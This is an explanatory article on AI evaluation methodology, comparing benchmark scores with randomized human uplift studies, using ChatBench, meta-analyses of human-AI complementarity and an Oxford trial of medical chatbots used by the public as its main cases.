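# Evaluating AI systems with benchmarks and human studies together

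## What benchmarks and human studies each measure

Much of the evidence about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, how they behave and how they affect their users comes from benchmarks and human studies. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators give to a model without a human user. In a human study, people use the model and researchers measure what they do with it. Most of the work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The two tests can give different results for these models. A model may do well on a set of questions by itself, while people who consult it on the same questions do no better than they would without it.

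### How a benchmark produces a score

The simplest benchmark is a multiple-choice exam. The evaluator gives the model each question and checks its answer against a key. The score, called accuracy, is the share of questions the model gets right. Tasks with many acceptable answers, such as drafting a laboratory protocol, need a rubric instead, which lists what a response must contain to earn each level of marks. A human rater can apply the rubric, but often a second language model, called an automated grader, does so. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to check automated graders against human judgments on a representative sample. It also warns that once evaluators decide to automate, they tend to shift toward measuring what a machine can easily score rather than what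 they set out to measure.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two meanings of an accuracy percentage. Benchmark accuracy is the model's score on the specific questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is the score it would get across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a larger margin of error because the test questions are only a sample, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

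Scores also depend on how evaluators word the prompts. To find the upper limit of a model's ability, evaluators rewrite the prompt over several runs until the model stops misreading the task, a practice that NAAIMES calls capability elicitation. A member of the public asking a question doesn't do this. Still, benchmarks are fast and repeatable, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes them as particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or resources, but unable to meet every objective.

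### How a trial with people works

In a randomized controlled trial, researchers decide at random who receives the intervention being studied. Medical researchers developed the method to test treatments, and economists and social scientists later adopted it. To study an AI system, researchers recruit participants, give them all the same tasks and randomly assign each one to a treatment arm, which has the AI system, or a control arm, which has an alternative such as web search.

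Each participant has two possible results: Y(1) with the system and Y(0) without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), but researchers can observe only one of the two results. Because the study assigns the system at random, the two groups are alike on average, even in traits no one measured. The difference between their average results therefore estimates the average effect. If 60 percent of participants with the system and 45 percent of those without it solve a problem, the estimate is 15 percentage points. Without random assignment, the same gap could arise because early adopters of AI tend to be more skilled.

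A randomized trial relies on the treatment staying the same throughout and not reaching the control group. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 researchers experienced in such trials, reports that both conditions are hard to meet with language models. Developers update their models during a study, and chatbots are now so common in ordinary work that it is hard to define a group without AI and harder still to keep its members from using it. The 16 studies discussed in the interviews ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

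### The dispute over "uplift"

Policy people and AI evaluators usually call these trials human uplift studies, but they disagree on what uplift means. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) described human uplift evaluations as assessing how "bad actors" might use advanced AI for real harmful tasks, compared with existing tools such as internet search. NAAIMES, of which the UK is a member, defines the studies without mentioning bad actors, as measuring whether AI meaningfully enhances a user's ability to carry out tasks, relative to a status quo. RAND, an American research organization, published advice on uplift studies in *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which proposes 33 rules for the field, counts RAND among those who use uplift to mean any increase in human performance.

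In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) distinguish research on ordinary work from research on misuse, although the experiments look much the same. Research on ordinary work measures the average gain for typical users, while research on misuse measures the largest gain for a determined user, and findings from the first do not readily carry over to the second. The researchers therefore use the term "harmful capability uplift" for the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. They measure it as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of people with the model and H is the performance of people without it. If participants complete 10 percent of a task unaided and 50 percent with the model, U is 5. If they complete nothing unaided, U goes to infinity, which the researchers treat as a sign of a wholly new capability.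 The ratio is easy to understand but does not show the starting point, so a rise from 1 to 5 percent gives the same U as a rise from 15 to 75 percent.

The other complaint about "uplift" is that the word presupposes an improvement. Paskov and colleagues call it a misnomer because access to AI did not improve performance in some trials, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* prefers the neutral "treatment effect". *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes the concept as poorly defined and hard to turn into a measurement, though clearer once researchers specify an actor with particular motives and resources.

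The name has stuck anyway. It does little harm if uplift is defined as the change in human performance caused by access to an AI system, compared with a stated alternative, and if everyone accepts that the change can be zero or negative. The alternative matters a good deal because a chatbot might produce a large uplift over no help and none over a search engine.

### User, grader, comparison standard

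"Human evaluation" is another loose phrase, because people take part in evaluations in different roles. In an uplift study, participants use the model, and researchers measure the participants' own results. Graders read what the model wrote and judge it. For instance, Google asked experts to judge its Gemini models' answers to 50 adversarial questions to gauge chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. Vaccaro and colleagues cite this exercise as a case of people serving as measuring instruments. The experts could judge whether an answer was accurate, but the exercise did not measure what a reader could do with it.

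People can also provide a baseline by taking the same test as the model, without its help, which shows whether a score of 10 percent is weak or impressive. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, argue that many comparisons of human and machine performance will mean little until researchers collect and report these baselines more carefully. An expert baseline differs from a control arm, whose members come from the same population as the people given the model. A model could outscore professional virologists on a written test and still leave novices no more competent than other novices with a search engine.

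Among engineers and regulators, "human in the loop" usually means a supervisor who catches mistakes made by a system already in service, such as a radiologist who must approve each finding before it goes into a patient's file. Having a supervisor does not by itself measure anything, but researchers can run an experiment on how well supervisors catch mistakes, and the supervisors then become users whose results count.

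### Performance and risk

Performance is how well a user's legitimate task gets done. Risk is the probability and severity of harm from use. In *Beyond Static AI Evaluations*, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) use "harm" for bad outcomes that have already occurred and "risk" for the potential for such outcomes. They also distinguish three types of risk. Absolute risk is all the risk that comes with using a model, marginal risk is the part that exceeds some baseline such as a web search, and residual risk is the part that remains after developers add safeguards. Uplift studies of misuse estimate marginal risk.

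Harm can come from error, when the model gives a wrong or misleading answer and the user acts on it. Evaluators call acting on wrong output over-reliance. Harm can also build up through repeated use, as when someone comes to depend on a chatbot for company or for decisions. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the same paper under a new title, explains why tests of single responses miss this kind of harm. Each reply may be harmless even though the pattern across the conversation is harmful, or the troubling behavior may appear only after several turns. A third source of harm is misuse, when someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, and the outcome gets worse as the model gets better at doing what that person asks.

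A medical chatbot's model might answer 90 percent of the questions on a licensing exam correctly. Each question gives the relevant findings in clinical language and offers a short list of answers. A man with a bad headache, however, might type two lines late at night and leave out his stiff neck because he does not know that it matters. Whether he goes to the emergency room or to bed depends on what he typed, whether the chatbot asked a follow-up question, and what he made of the reply. The exam covers none of this, so the score does not establish how well the chatbot would work for him. In a trial led by the University of Oxford, members of the public who used chatbots to assess medical scenarios did much worse than the same models did alone. The exam score also does not establish how risky the chatbot is. It does not measure how often users would notice wrong answers, or what would happen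 to an anxious person who consulted the chatbot every evening for a year. Nor does it measure whether the chatbot would help someone who wanted to poison a relative, and a high mark in pharmacology is, if anything, a bad sign there.

### Four kinds of validity

Human studies can also mislead, and social scientists sort the ways this happens into four categories. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* takes these categories from a standard 2002 text by Shadish, Cook and Campbell and applies them to AI.

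A study has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. Counting words and grammatical errors, for example, is not enough to show that a chatbot improves "writing quality". Benchmarks have this problem just as often. Internal validity is about whether the AI caused the measured difference. If people in the control arm hear about the tool from colleagues and secretly start using it, the trial will understate the effect. A study has external validity if its result carries over to other people and settings. Results on short, tidy coding puzzles may not carry over to software projects that a team works on for days. Statistical conclusion validity depends on whether the data are strong enough to support the claim. A trial with 30 people in each arm will usually fail to detect a moderate effect.

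Papers don't always use these terms the same way. *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* uses "internal validity" to mean whether the chosen questions and prompts measure the intended property, which most methodologists would call construct validity.

Researchers disagree about how strict the statistics should be. The 33 guidelines ask for a significance threshold of 0.005 for novel claims about AI's effects, ten times stricter than the customary 0.05, on the grounds that early false positives set bad precedents in a young field. Where the outcome might be a catastrophe, Vaccaro and colleagues would rather have a false alarm than miss a danger, so they keep the 0.05 threshold and ask for enough participants to give a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* abandons hypothesis testing for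 uplift studies after a trial of its protocol on volunteers, and recommends describing in detail how people's behavior changes. The first two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because a false positive about productivity and a false negative about weapons have very different consequences. The third is harder to accept when a developer or a government has to make a decision, because a detailed description of a few participants doesn't establish how large the effect is.

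### Where the approach came from

Researchers in human-computer interaction had studied how people use software for decades before anyone systematically studied how people use language models. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues made an influential early attempt in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022). They recorded 1,015 interactions between people and four language models of the GPT-3 generation, across five tasks that included crosswords, summarization and conversation. For question answering, they drew 30 questions from a well-known benchmark and recruited 342 online workers, who each answered half of a quiz with a model's help and half without. The model received a question only if the user typed it in.

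On average, users did best with TextDavinci, answering 69 percent of questions correctly, against 48 to 54 percent with the other three models. But the models' ranking when working alone did not always match their ranking as assistants. TextBabbage had the worst accuracy alone, yet it was the best assistant on nutrition questions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such reversals were in the minority, and there were only six questions per subject, so the nutrition result is weak evidence for any general rule. On the crosswords, users rated TextDavinci as significantly more helpful than the other models, although its help clearly raised accuracy on only one of the five puzzles. These models are long obsolete, but the ChatBench dataset later used the same design on a larger scale.

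Lee's group was mainly interested in how well the models served their users. *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* applied the idea to safety. It used the term "human interaction evaluations", from earlier work by Weidinger and colleagues, for assessments of the process or outcome of a person engaging with a model. The paper argued that tests of the model alone can miss harms that arise only in use, but can also exaggerate danger, because a model that produces falsehoods is less dangerous if people consistently spot and reject them. In a review of 21 existing studies, the researchers found that most had people simply read a model's output or chat with it freely. Few had people work with the model on a task, even though people would be doing this if they used a model to plan a cyberattack or write propaganda.

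The paper takes seriously the objections to human studies: trials are expensive, models change before anyone can replicate the results, online recruits do not resemble the world's users, and exposing participants to harmful output raises ethical problems. It does not propose abolishing benchmarks, and it calls for human studies partly as a check on them. In the later version, Ibrahim and colleagues explain that once experiments with people have linked a particular model behavior to a particular effect on users, evaluators can test new models for that behavior automatically, at a fraction of the cost.

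## Testing the model, the person and the two together on the same questions

The question-answering experiment by Lee and colleagues used 30 questions, too few to establish much about any one subject. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) ran a larger version with 396 questions and newer models. For each question they collected three scores: AI-alone (the model by itself), user-alone (people without the model) and user-AI (people using the model). Because all three scores are based on the same questions, differences between them can't come from one test being easier.

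### Turning exam questions into conversations

The questions came from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. OpenAI, Google and Meta have published their models' MMLU scores. Chang and colleagues chose elementary, high school and college mathematics, conceptual physics, and moral scenarios, in which the test-taker decides whether a described action is clearly wrong. The three mathematics sets let them see how the effect of AI changes as questions get harder for people.

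Some MMLU questions have faulty wording or a wrong answer key, which makes correct answers look like mistakes. MMLU-Redux, an earlier project, had checked 100 questions from each subject by hand, and between 92 and 99 percent passed in the five chosen sets. Chang's team then gave the questions to o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and inspected every one it got wrong. The questions that passed both checks, 228 in mathematics and 84 in each of the other two subjects, were grouped into batches of 12. Each mathematics batch had only two college questions, because people in the pilots found these so hard that they tended to accept the chatbot's first answer.

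Each participant received a random batch of questions. In Phase 1 they answered three without help, and in Phase 2 they answered the other nine with an unnamed "AI Chatbot". The chatbot was either GPT-4o, a strong OpenAI model at the time, or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model from Meta, chosen at random. Participants had to send it at least one message per question, but the researchers gave no advice on how to use it.

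The study also prevented participants from copying and pasting the question, both to imitate people who have to put their own question into words and to make it harder to consult another chatbot. The restriction probably lowers user-AI accuracy for anyone who would normally have the text at hand, such as a student with a worksheet.

Phase 2 had two conditions. In the "answer-first" condition, participants answered each question alone before they opened the chat. The researchers could then compare the same person's answers to the same question with and without AI, which makes the estimate more precise and shows which answers changed. However, someone who has already worked through a problem may use a chatbot differently from someone who starts with it. In the "direct-to-AI" condition, participants could use the chatbot immediately, as most people would at home, but the user-alone answers then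 had to come from other participants. Answering first made little difference to accuracy with AI, which differed by at most six points between the conditions in any subject, although people using Llama did slightly better in all five subjects when they answered first.

Participants earned $5 for about 25 minutes of work, plus 10 cents for each correct answer. The bonus was meant to give them a real user's motive to get the right answer, but it also gave them a reason to cheat by looking answers up. To check for cheating, the researchers compared a pilot of 60 people who could earn the bonus with an earlier pilot of 100 who could not. Accuracy was only about three points higher with the bonus. In 63 of 66 cases where someone replaced a wrong answer with a right one, the new answer matched the chatbot's, so people were apparently relying on the chatbot rather than looking answers up.

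The main study recruited 650 workers in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. The published dataset contains 7,336 conversations, including those from the pilots, but the analyses use only data from the main study. The dataset also contains about 144,000 answers. Most of these came from the models alone, because each model answered each question 50 times in each of three formats.

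### The answer format changes the model's score

Leaderboards usually test a model on MMLU in a letter-only format. The prompt tells the model to reply with only A, B, C or D, which makes marking simple. Chang and colleagues ran this format both with and without five sample questions in the prompt. They also tried a free-text format. They sent the question and its four options without instructions, let the model write an answer of any length, and used GPT-4o to extract the final choice. Models like these do their working in the text they produce, so a one-letter limit stops them from writing out their working before they answer.

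The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The letter-only scores are for prompts with the five sample questions.

| Subject and model | User-alone | AI-alone, letter-only | AI-alone, free-text | User-AI, direct-to-AI | User-AI, answer-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary math, GPT-4o | 78 | 74 | 99 | 92 | 90 |
| High school math, GPT-4o | 41 | 49 | 85 | 70 | 73 |
| College math, GPT-4o | 28 | 44 | 73 | 52 | 52 |
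| Physics, GPT-4o | 55 | 96 | 97 | 84 | 84 |
| Moral scenarios, GPT-4o | 73 | 80 | 72 | 79 | 78 |
| Elementary math, Llama | 81 | 43 | 88 | 86 | 90 |
| High school math, Llama | 45 | 30 | 64 | 62 | 64 |
| College math, Llama | 40 | 30 | 41 | 46 | 48 |
| Physics, Llama | 46 | 57 | 62 | 67 | 73 |
| Moral scenarios, Llama | 79 | 31 | 49 | 72 | 74 |

GPT-4o scored 49 percent on high school mathematics when it answered with only a letter and 85 percent when it could write out its working. The format made little difference in physics, and GPT-4o did somewhat worse on moral scenarios when it answered in free text. Across the ten rows, the letter-only score differed from user-AI accuracy by an average of 21 points, while the free-text score differed by an average of 10.

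Other studies have found similar shifts, though the direction depends on what changes. ChatBench's free-text format still showed the model the four options. Scores tend to fall when the options are removed. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that chatbots got 86.9 percent of 850 test items right with options and 70 to 71 percent without them, and that their ranking stayed the same. But in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), several models changed rank when they had to answer without options. Models could also often answer items from popular benchmarks without seeing the question.

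The marking rule can matter as much as the prompt. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) asked models to reason step by step, but its marking program accepted a reply only if the reply or its last line began with the correct letter. The models' replies opened with words such as "Let" or "First", so measured accuracy collapsed. A more lenient program, which searched the same replies for a standalone letter, gave 47 to 71 percent. It gave 73 to 89 percent when the models were not asked to reason.

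The AI-alone score is fairest to compare with users' results when the test conditions match those in which people use the model as closely as possible. Free-text answers are closer to those conditions than letter-only answers. Chang's team also matched the chatbot's temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary between runs.

### What people got out of the models

Even with free-text scores as the comparison, people using GPT-4o did significantly worse than GPT-4o alone in every subject except moral scenarios. People using Llama did about as well as Llama alone in mathematics. On moral scenarios they beat Llama alone by more than 20 points, but people without AI scored higher still, at 79 percent compared with 72 to 74 percent for people using AI.

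As a result, the two models were much closer in use than on the benchmark. GPT-4o led Llama by an average of 25 points in free text on the benchmark, but with users it led by 9 points in the direct-to-AI condition and 5 in answer-first. A company deciding whether a small, cheap model is good enough might choose differently depending on which figures it saw.

The benchmark also predicted results on individual questions poorly, which the averages don't show. The correlation between free-text accuracy and user-AI accuracy was 0.45 in the direct-to-AI condition and 0.46 in answer-first. Some of the mismatch is noise, since only a handful of people answered each question with a given model. But when the researchers simulated users who matched the model's free-text accuracy except for noise, the correlation was still between 0.88 and 0.94. AI-alone scores were even worse at predicting how much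 people improved, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.27. A formula that combined user-alone and AI-alone accuracy predicted user-AI accuracy better, but its correlation was only 0.55 for answer-first and 0.63 for direct-to-AI. The researchers also used the conversations to train a simulated user.

The conversations explain much of this. In a benchmark, the model receives the full question and its answer is scored. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the conversations and found that only 34 percent followed this pattern, meaning that the user's first real prompt was a nearly exact version of the question, the model answered, and the user submitted that answer.

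GPT-4o answered some questions correctly in all 50 free-text attempts, yet users got those questions wrong in more than 300 conversations with it. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36 percent of those conversations, so most of the errors did not come from users ignoring good advice. It gave a wrong answer in 21 percent and no clear answer in 43 percent. Users had often asked a related but different question, or left out a number that the problem needed.

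In some conversations, users also reached the right answer to questions that the model alone almost always got wrong. In nearly half of these, the model gave the right answer, apparently because of how the user prompted it. In others, the user chose correctly even though the model did not give the right answer, which happened more often with Llama.

### Uplift and the gap to the better of the two

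With all three scores, researchers can calculate two quantities:

uplift = user-AI − user-alone

gap to the better alone = user-AI − the higher of user-alone and AI-alone

The gap is the pair's accuracy minus the accuracy of its stronger member working alone. If the gap is negative, it is better for the stronger member to work alone, provided that this is practical and only accuracy matters.

For high school mathematics with GPT-4o in the direct-to-AI condition, uplift is 70 − 41, or 29 points. The gap between the joint score and the AI-alone score is 70 − 85, or −15 points, using the free-text score, and 70 − 49, or +21 points, using the letter-only score. The same participants therefore appear either to reduce the model's accuracy or to do better with the model than either could alone, depending on how the researchers prompted the model when they tested it without a participant. Uplift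 doesn't have this problem because it isn't calculated from AI-alone accuracy.

The answer-first condition also shows what uplift consists of. After using the chatbot, participants corrected 54 percent of their wrong answers and changed 10 percent of their right ones to wrong ones. Suppose someone gets 40 percent of questions right alone. At these rates, they keep nine-tenths of those, or 36 percent of all questions, and correct 54 percent of the remaining 60 percent, which adds about 32 points. The total is roughly 68 percent, an uplift of 28 points. If the model scores 85 percent alone, the gap is −17 points.

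At these rates, people who already get more than about 84 percent of the questions right would score lower with the chatbot, because they have few wrong answers to correct and many right ones that could change to wrong ones. In practice the rates would probably vary with skill, since people who know a subject well should be better at spotting bad advice.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalyzed the ChatBench data with a statistical model that accounts for question difficulty and estimates each person's ability when working alone and when working with AI. They estimated an average gain of 24 points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama. The two abilities were only moderately correlated, at 0.34, so the people who did best alone were not always the best with AI. However, three questions give only a rough measure of someone's ability alone, and the correlation was 0.64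 among participants who had answered six.

Riedl and Weidmann also conclude that people using GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, the opposite of what Chang's team found with free text. The disagreement seems to come from the answer format. Riedl and Weidmann report AI-alone accuracy of 71 percent for GPT-4o and 39 percent for Llama, exactly matching the averages of ChatBench's letter-only scores across the 396 questions. The free-text scores average 87 percent for GPT-4o and 64 percent for Llama. People with GPT-4o averaged about 78 percent, above GPT-4o's letter-only score but below its free-text score. People with Llama averaged about 70 percent, above Llama's score in either format. The claim that people and AI achieve more together than either does alone is therefore much better supported for Llama, the weaker model, than for GPT-4o.

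### What the pooled evidence shows

Researchers made three-way comparisons well before chatbots became common, mostly with systems that classified images or made predictions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It uses "human augmentation" for a positive uplift and "human-AI synergy" for a positive gap. To combine results measured in different units, it uses Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

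On average, people did better with AI than without it (an uplift of 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (a gap of −0.23). The gap was +0.46 when people were better alone and −0.54 when the AI was.

In one set of experiments, people and AI together outperformed the AI alone on the task where people were better than the AI, but not on the task where they were worse. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 and the two together 69. On identifying birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 and the two together 90. The human made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems reviewed by Vaccaro and colleagues, who suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. ChatBench fits this pattern. In mathematics, people working with GPT-4o scored lower than the model alone, but people working with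 the weaker Llama did not score lower than Llama alone.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. They used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers, and checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves. By late October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Average uplift was 0.53 and the average gap was −0.35, the same pattern as before.

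The estimate of the gap is less certain than the estimate of uplift because it comes from only 171 results. Most experiments with generative AI never measured the AI alone, even though doing so costs little compared with recruiting people. Picking the better of two imperfectly measured scores also makes the gap look slightly worse than it is, because the higher score is more likely to have been inflated by chance. The uplift estimate is uncertain too because smaller experiments reported larger effects, which can be a sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

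In *AutoAnalysis*, online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. This is a reason for caution about ChatBench, whose participants were all paid online workers. Results for professionals are mixed too. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of clinicians who used language models. In the studies that tested clinicians alone, the model alone and the two together, clinicians with a model did not always beat the model alone.

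### Newer models and other kinds of question

ChatBench has other limits. Its participants answered questions someone else chose, and they picked from four options, so a random guess would be right one time in four. Both of its models are far behind current ones. Stronger models leave less room for a positive gap, and GPT-4o already scored 99 percent on elementary mathematics, which left almost none.

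*Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) compared models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters (a rough measure of size) that looked up passages in documents before answering. People working with each model did better than the model alone. People using the 70-billion model did clearly better than those using the 3-billion one, but not measurably better than those using the 8-billion one. GPT-4o's lead in ChatBench similarly shrank when people were involved.

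*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used harder material, including graduate-level science questions and tests of whether a speaker is lying. It compared more than 420 online participants with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model. The model scored 68.9 percent and individual people scored 43.5 percent. The researchers first tried a rule that chose between the model's answer and an unaided person's answer based on how confident each was. This scored 69.3 percent, barely better than the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

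They then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose by about 10 points, from 28.4 to 38.3 percent. The model alone scored 37.7 percent, so people with its help did better by 0.6 points, or less than one question in a test of 122. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, though the latter increase was not statistically significant.

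Participants in that experiment could read the model's suggestions but could not question it about them, which may have affected how much the suggestions helped. Riedl and Weidmann also analyzed an older dataset in which 1,621 people received fixed AI advice with explanations. On every question where the advice was wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. In ChatBench, where people could converse with the model, Riedl and Weidmann found gains even on questions they classed as beyond the model. However, if they used letter-only scores to class the questions, the model could have solved some of them in free text.

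*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger positive gap from a quiz tournament. Twenty-three experienced players formed teams, and each team chose two AI teammates from a pool of 16 systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The human players first agreed on an answer, then saw the AI systems' answers, confidence scores and explanations before giving a final answer. They were right 42.8 percent of the time before seeing the AI answers and 81.7 percent afterward. An AI teammate picked at random was right 59.4 percent of the time. Someone who always knew which of the two AI teammates to believe would have been right 77.6 percent of the time.

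The tournament favored teamwork in several ways. Gor and colleagues had the questions written so that people and AI systems would struggle with different parts. Players also had two AI teammates, and agreement between the two was a useful signal. The players were experts in this kind of quiz, and they kept 98 percent of their initially correct answers, compared with 90 percent for ChatBench's participants.

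People can still contribute on ordinary benchmarks, but it is hard to predict where. On all eight datasets in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), people correctly answered some questions that both Gemini and Claude Sonnet missed. The researchers also looked at questions on which Sonnet gave different answers when asked repeatedly, since these seemed good candidates for handing to a person. When people and Sonnet disagreed on these questions in CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge, people were right 33 times and Sonnet 17 times. On a set of safety questions, Sonnet was right 17 times and people 11 times. Passing the model's uncertain answers to a person would therefore have helped on CulturalBench but done harm on the safety questions.

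## Finding where the model's knowledge fails to reach the user's decision

In ChatBench, the model's correct answers sometimes failed to reach the user. The medical trial led by the University of Oxford measured how much is lost at each step. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues compared what three models could diagnose alone, what they suggested in conversation with members of the public, and what those people decided afterward.

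### Ten scenarios and two questions

Three doctors revised ten scenarios about everyday illness until they agreed on the best course of action for each. The scenarios address the participant as the patient. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. Others describe gallstones, pneumonia and a common cold. Each gives symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, including more detail than the case requires, so participants have to work out what matters.

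For each scenario, participants chose which health service they needed from five options, ranging from self-care to an ambulance, and named every medical condition they thought relevant. Four more doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the possible diagnoses for each scenario. A participant's list of conditions was scored as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' combined list. A program matched the conditions, allowing for misspellings. On a sample of 200 answers that the researchers had scored by hand, it wrongly accepted two and wrongly rejected two.

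The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific between August and October 2024, and balanced the groups to resemble the national population. They randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Command R+ (a Cohere model that searches the internet before it answers) or a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

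### Where the right diagnosis went missing

To test the models alone, the researchers gave each one the full text of every scenario 60 times and asked it the same two questions. They also searched the participants' conversations for relevant conditions. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
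| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Participant names a relevant condition at the end | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |

The control group did significantly better than people with any of the chatbots. heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*, a German news report on the trial, gives the control group's result as 47 percent, so uplift was negative by at least 12 points. Control participants were also more likely to name one of the serious conditions the doctors had marked as red flags.

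Access to a chatbot made no measurable difference to the course of action people chose, which matters more to a patient's health than naming the illness. About 43 percent of answers were right, compared with 20 percent for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. Without users, GPT-4o chose the right service in 64.7 percent of cases, Command R+ in 55.5 percent and Llama 3 in 48.8 percent, and Llama 3's lead over its own users was small enough to be chance. Because the models themselves were often wrong, better conversations could improve people's choices only to a limited extent.

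For diagnosis, the average fell 26 points, from 94.9 percent with the models alone to about 69 percent in conversation. It fell at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's answer, so the larger loss came after the model had mentioned a correct possibility.

One reason is that the model had usually suggested wrong conditions too. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34 percent of the time, so participants could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad ones. Command R+ suggested a relevant condition more often than the other models, yet its users' final answers contained the fewest relevant conditions.

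The scoring rule may explain part of the drop. An answer counts as correct if at least one listed condition matches, which favors long lists. Most participants wrote down only one or two conditions, while a model answering the same question directly can easily list several.

### Reading the transcripts

These counts show where the right diagnosis was lost but not why. A relevant condition might never come up because the user left out a symptom, or because the model misread what the user wrote. The researchers therefore read 30 transcripts, one chosen at random for each pairing of model and scenario. For each, they recorded whether the user's first message contained enough to identify the condition, whether the whole conversation did, how accurate the model's suggestions were, and whether the user followed them.

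In 16 of the 30 conversations, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The sample is small, at 30 of 1,800 transcripts, so the true share of incomplete first messages could plausibly be from about 35 to 70 percent.

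The models also made mistakes. In two conversations the model started with a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones when the user gave more details. In two others it responded almost entirely to a single unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation the model gave part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number, though the participants lived in the UK. Users sometimes recovered from such errors. For example, Llama 3 at first misinterpreted the symptoms of renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, but the user steered the conversation to the right conclusion.

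Some users also made it harder for the model to help. Several mainly asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which limited the range of answers. One seemed to withhold information deliberately to test the model's suggestions against it later. Another explained a decision by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

It can be hard to tell whether the model or the user caused an error. Two participants were given the headache scenario, which describes a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o recommended emergency care to the one who added that the headache had come on suddenly, and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat the pair as an example of the model's inconsistency, because the messages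 were so similar, but a reader could also attribute the error to the second user, who didn't mention that the headache was sudden.

Lumley (2026), a biostatistician, argues in *Medical chatbots* that a chatbot that gives medical advice should be able to learn what to ask people without medical training, as doctors have to. This is Lumley's answer to whether it is unfair to blame a chatbot for information it never received. If so, coders need to record whether the model asked about a missing symptom as well as whether the user mentioned it.

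### Exam questions on the same conditions

The Oxford team also checked whether a standard exam would have predicted these results. They used MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions, and selected 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios. For each scenario, they compared each model's score on the related questions with the accuracy of that model's users. Across three models and ten scenarios, the exam score was higher than users' accuracy in identifying the condition in all 30 comparisons, and higher than their accuracy in choosing the course of action in 26.

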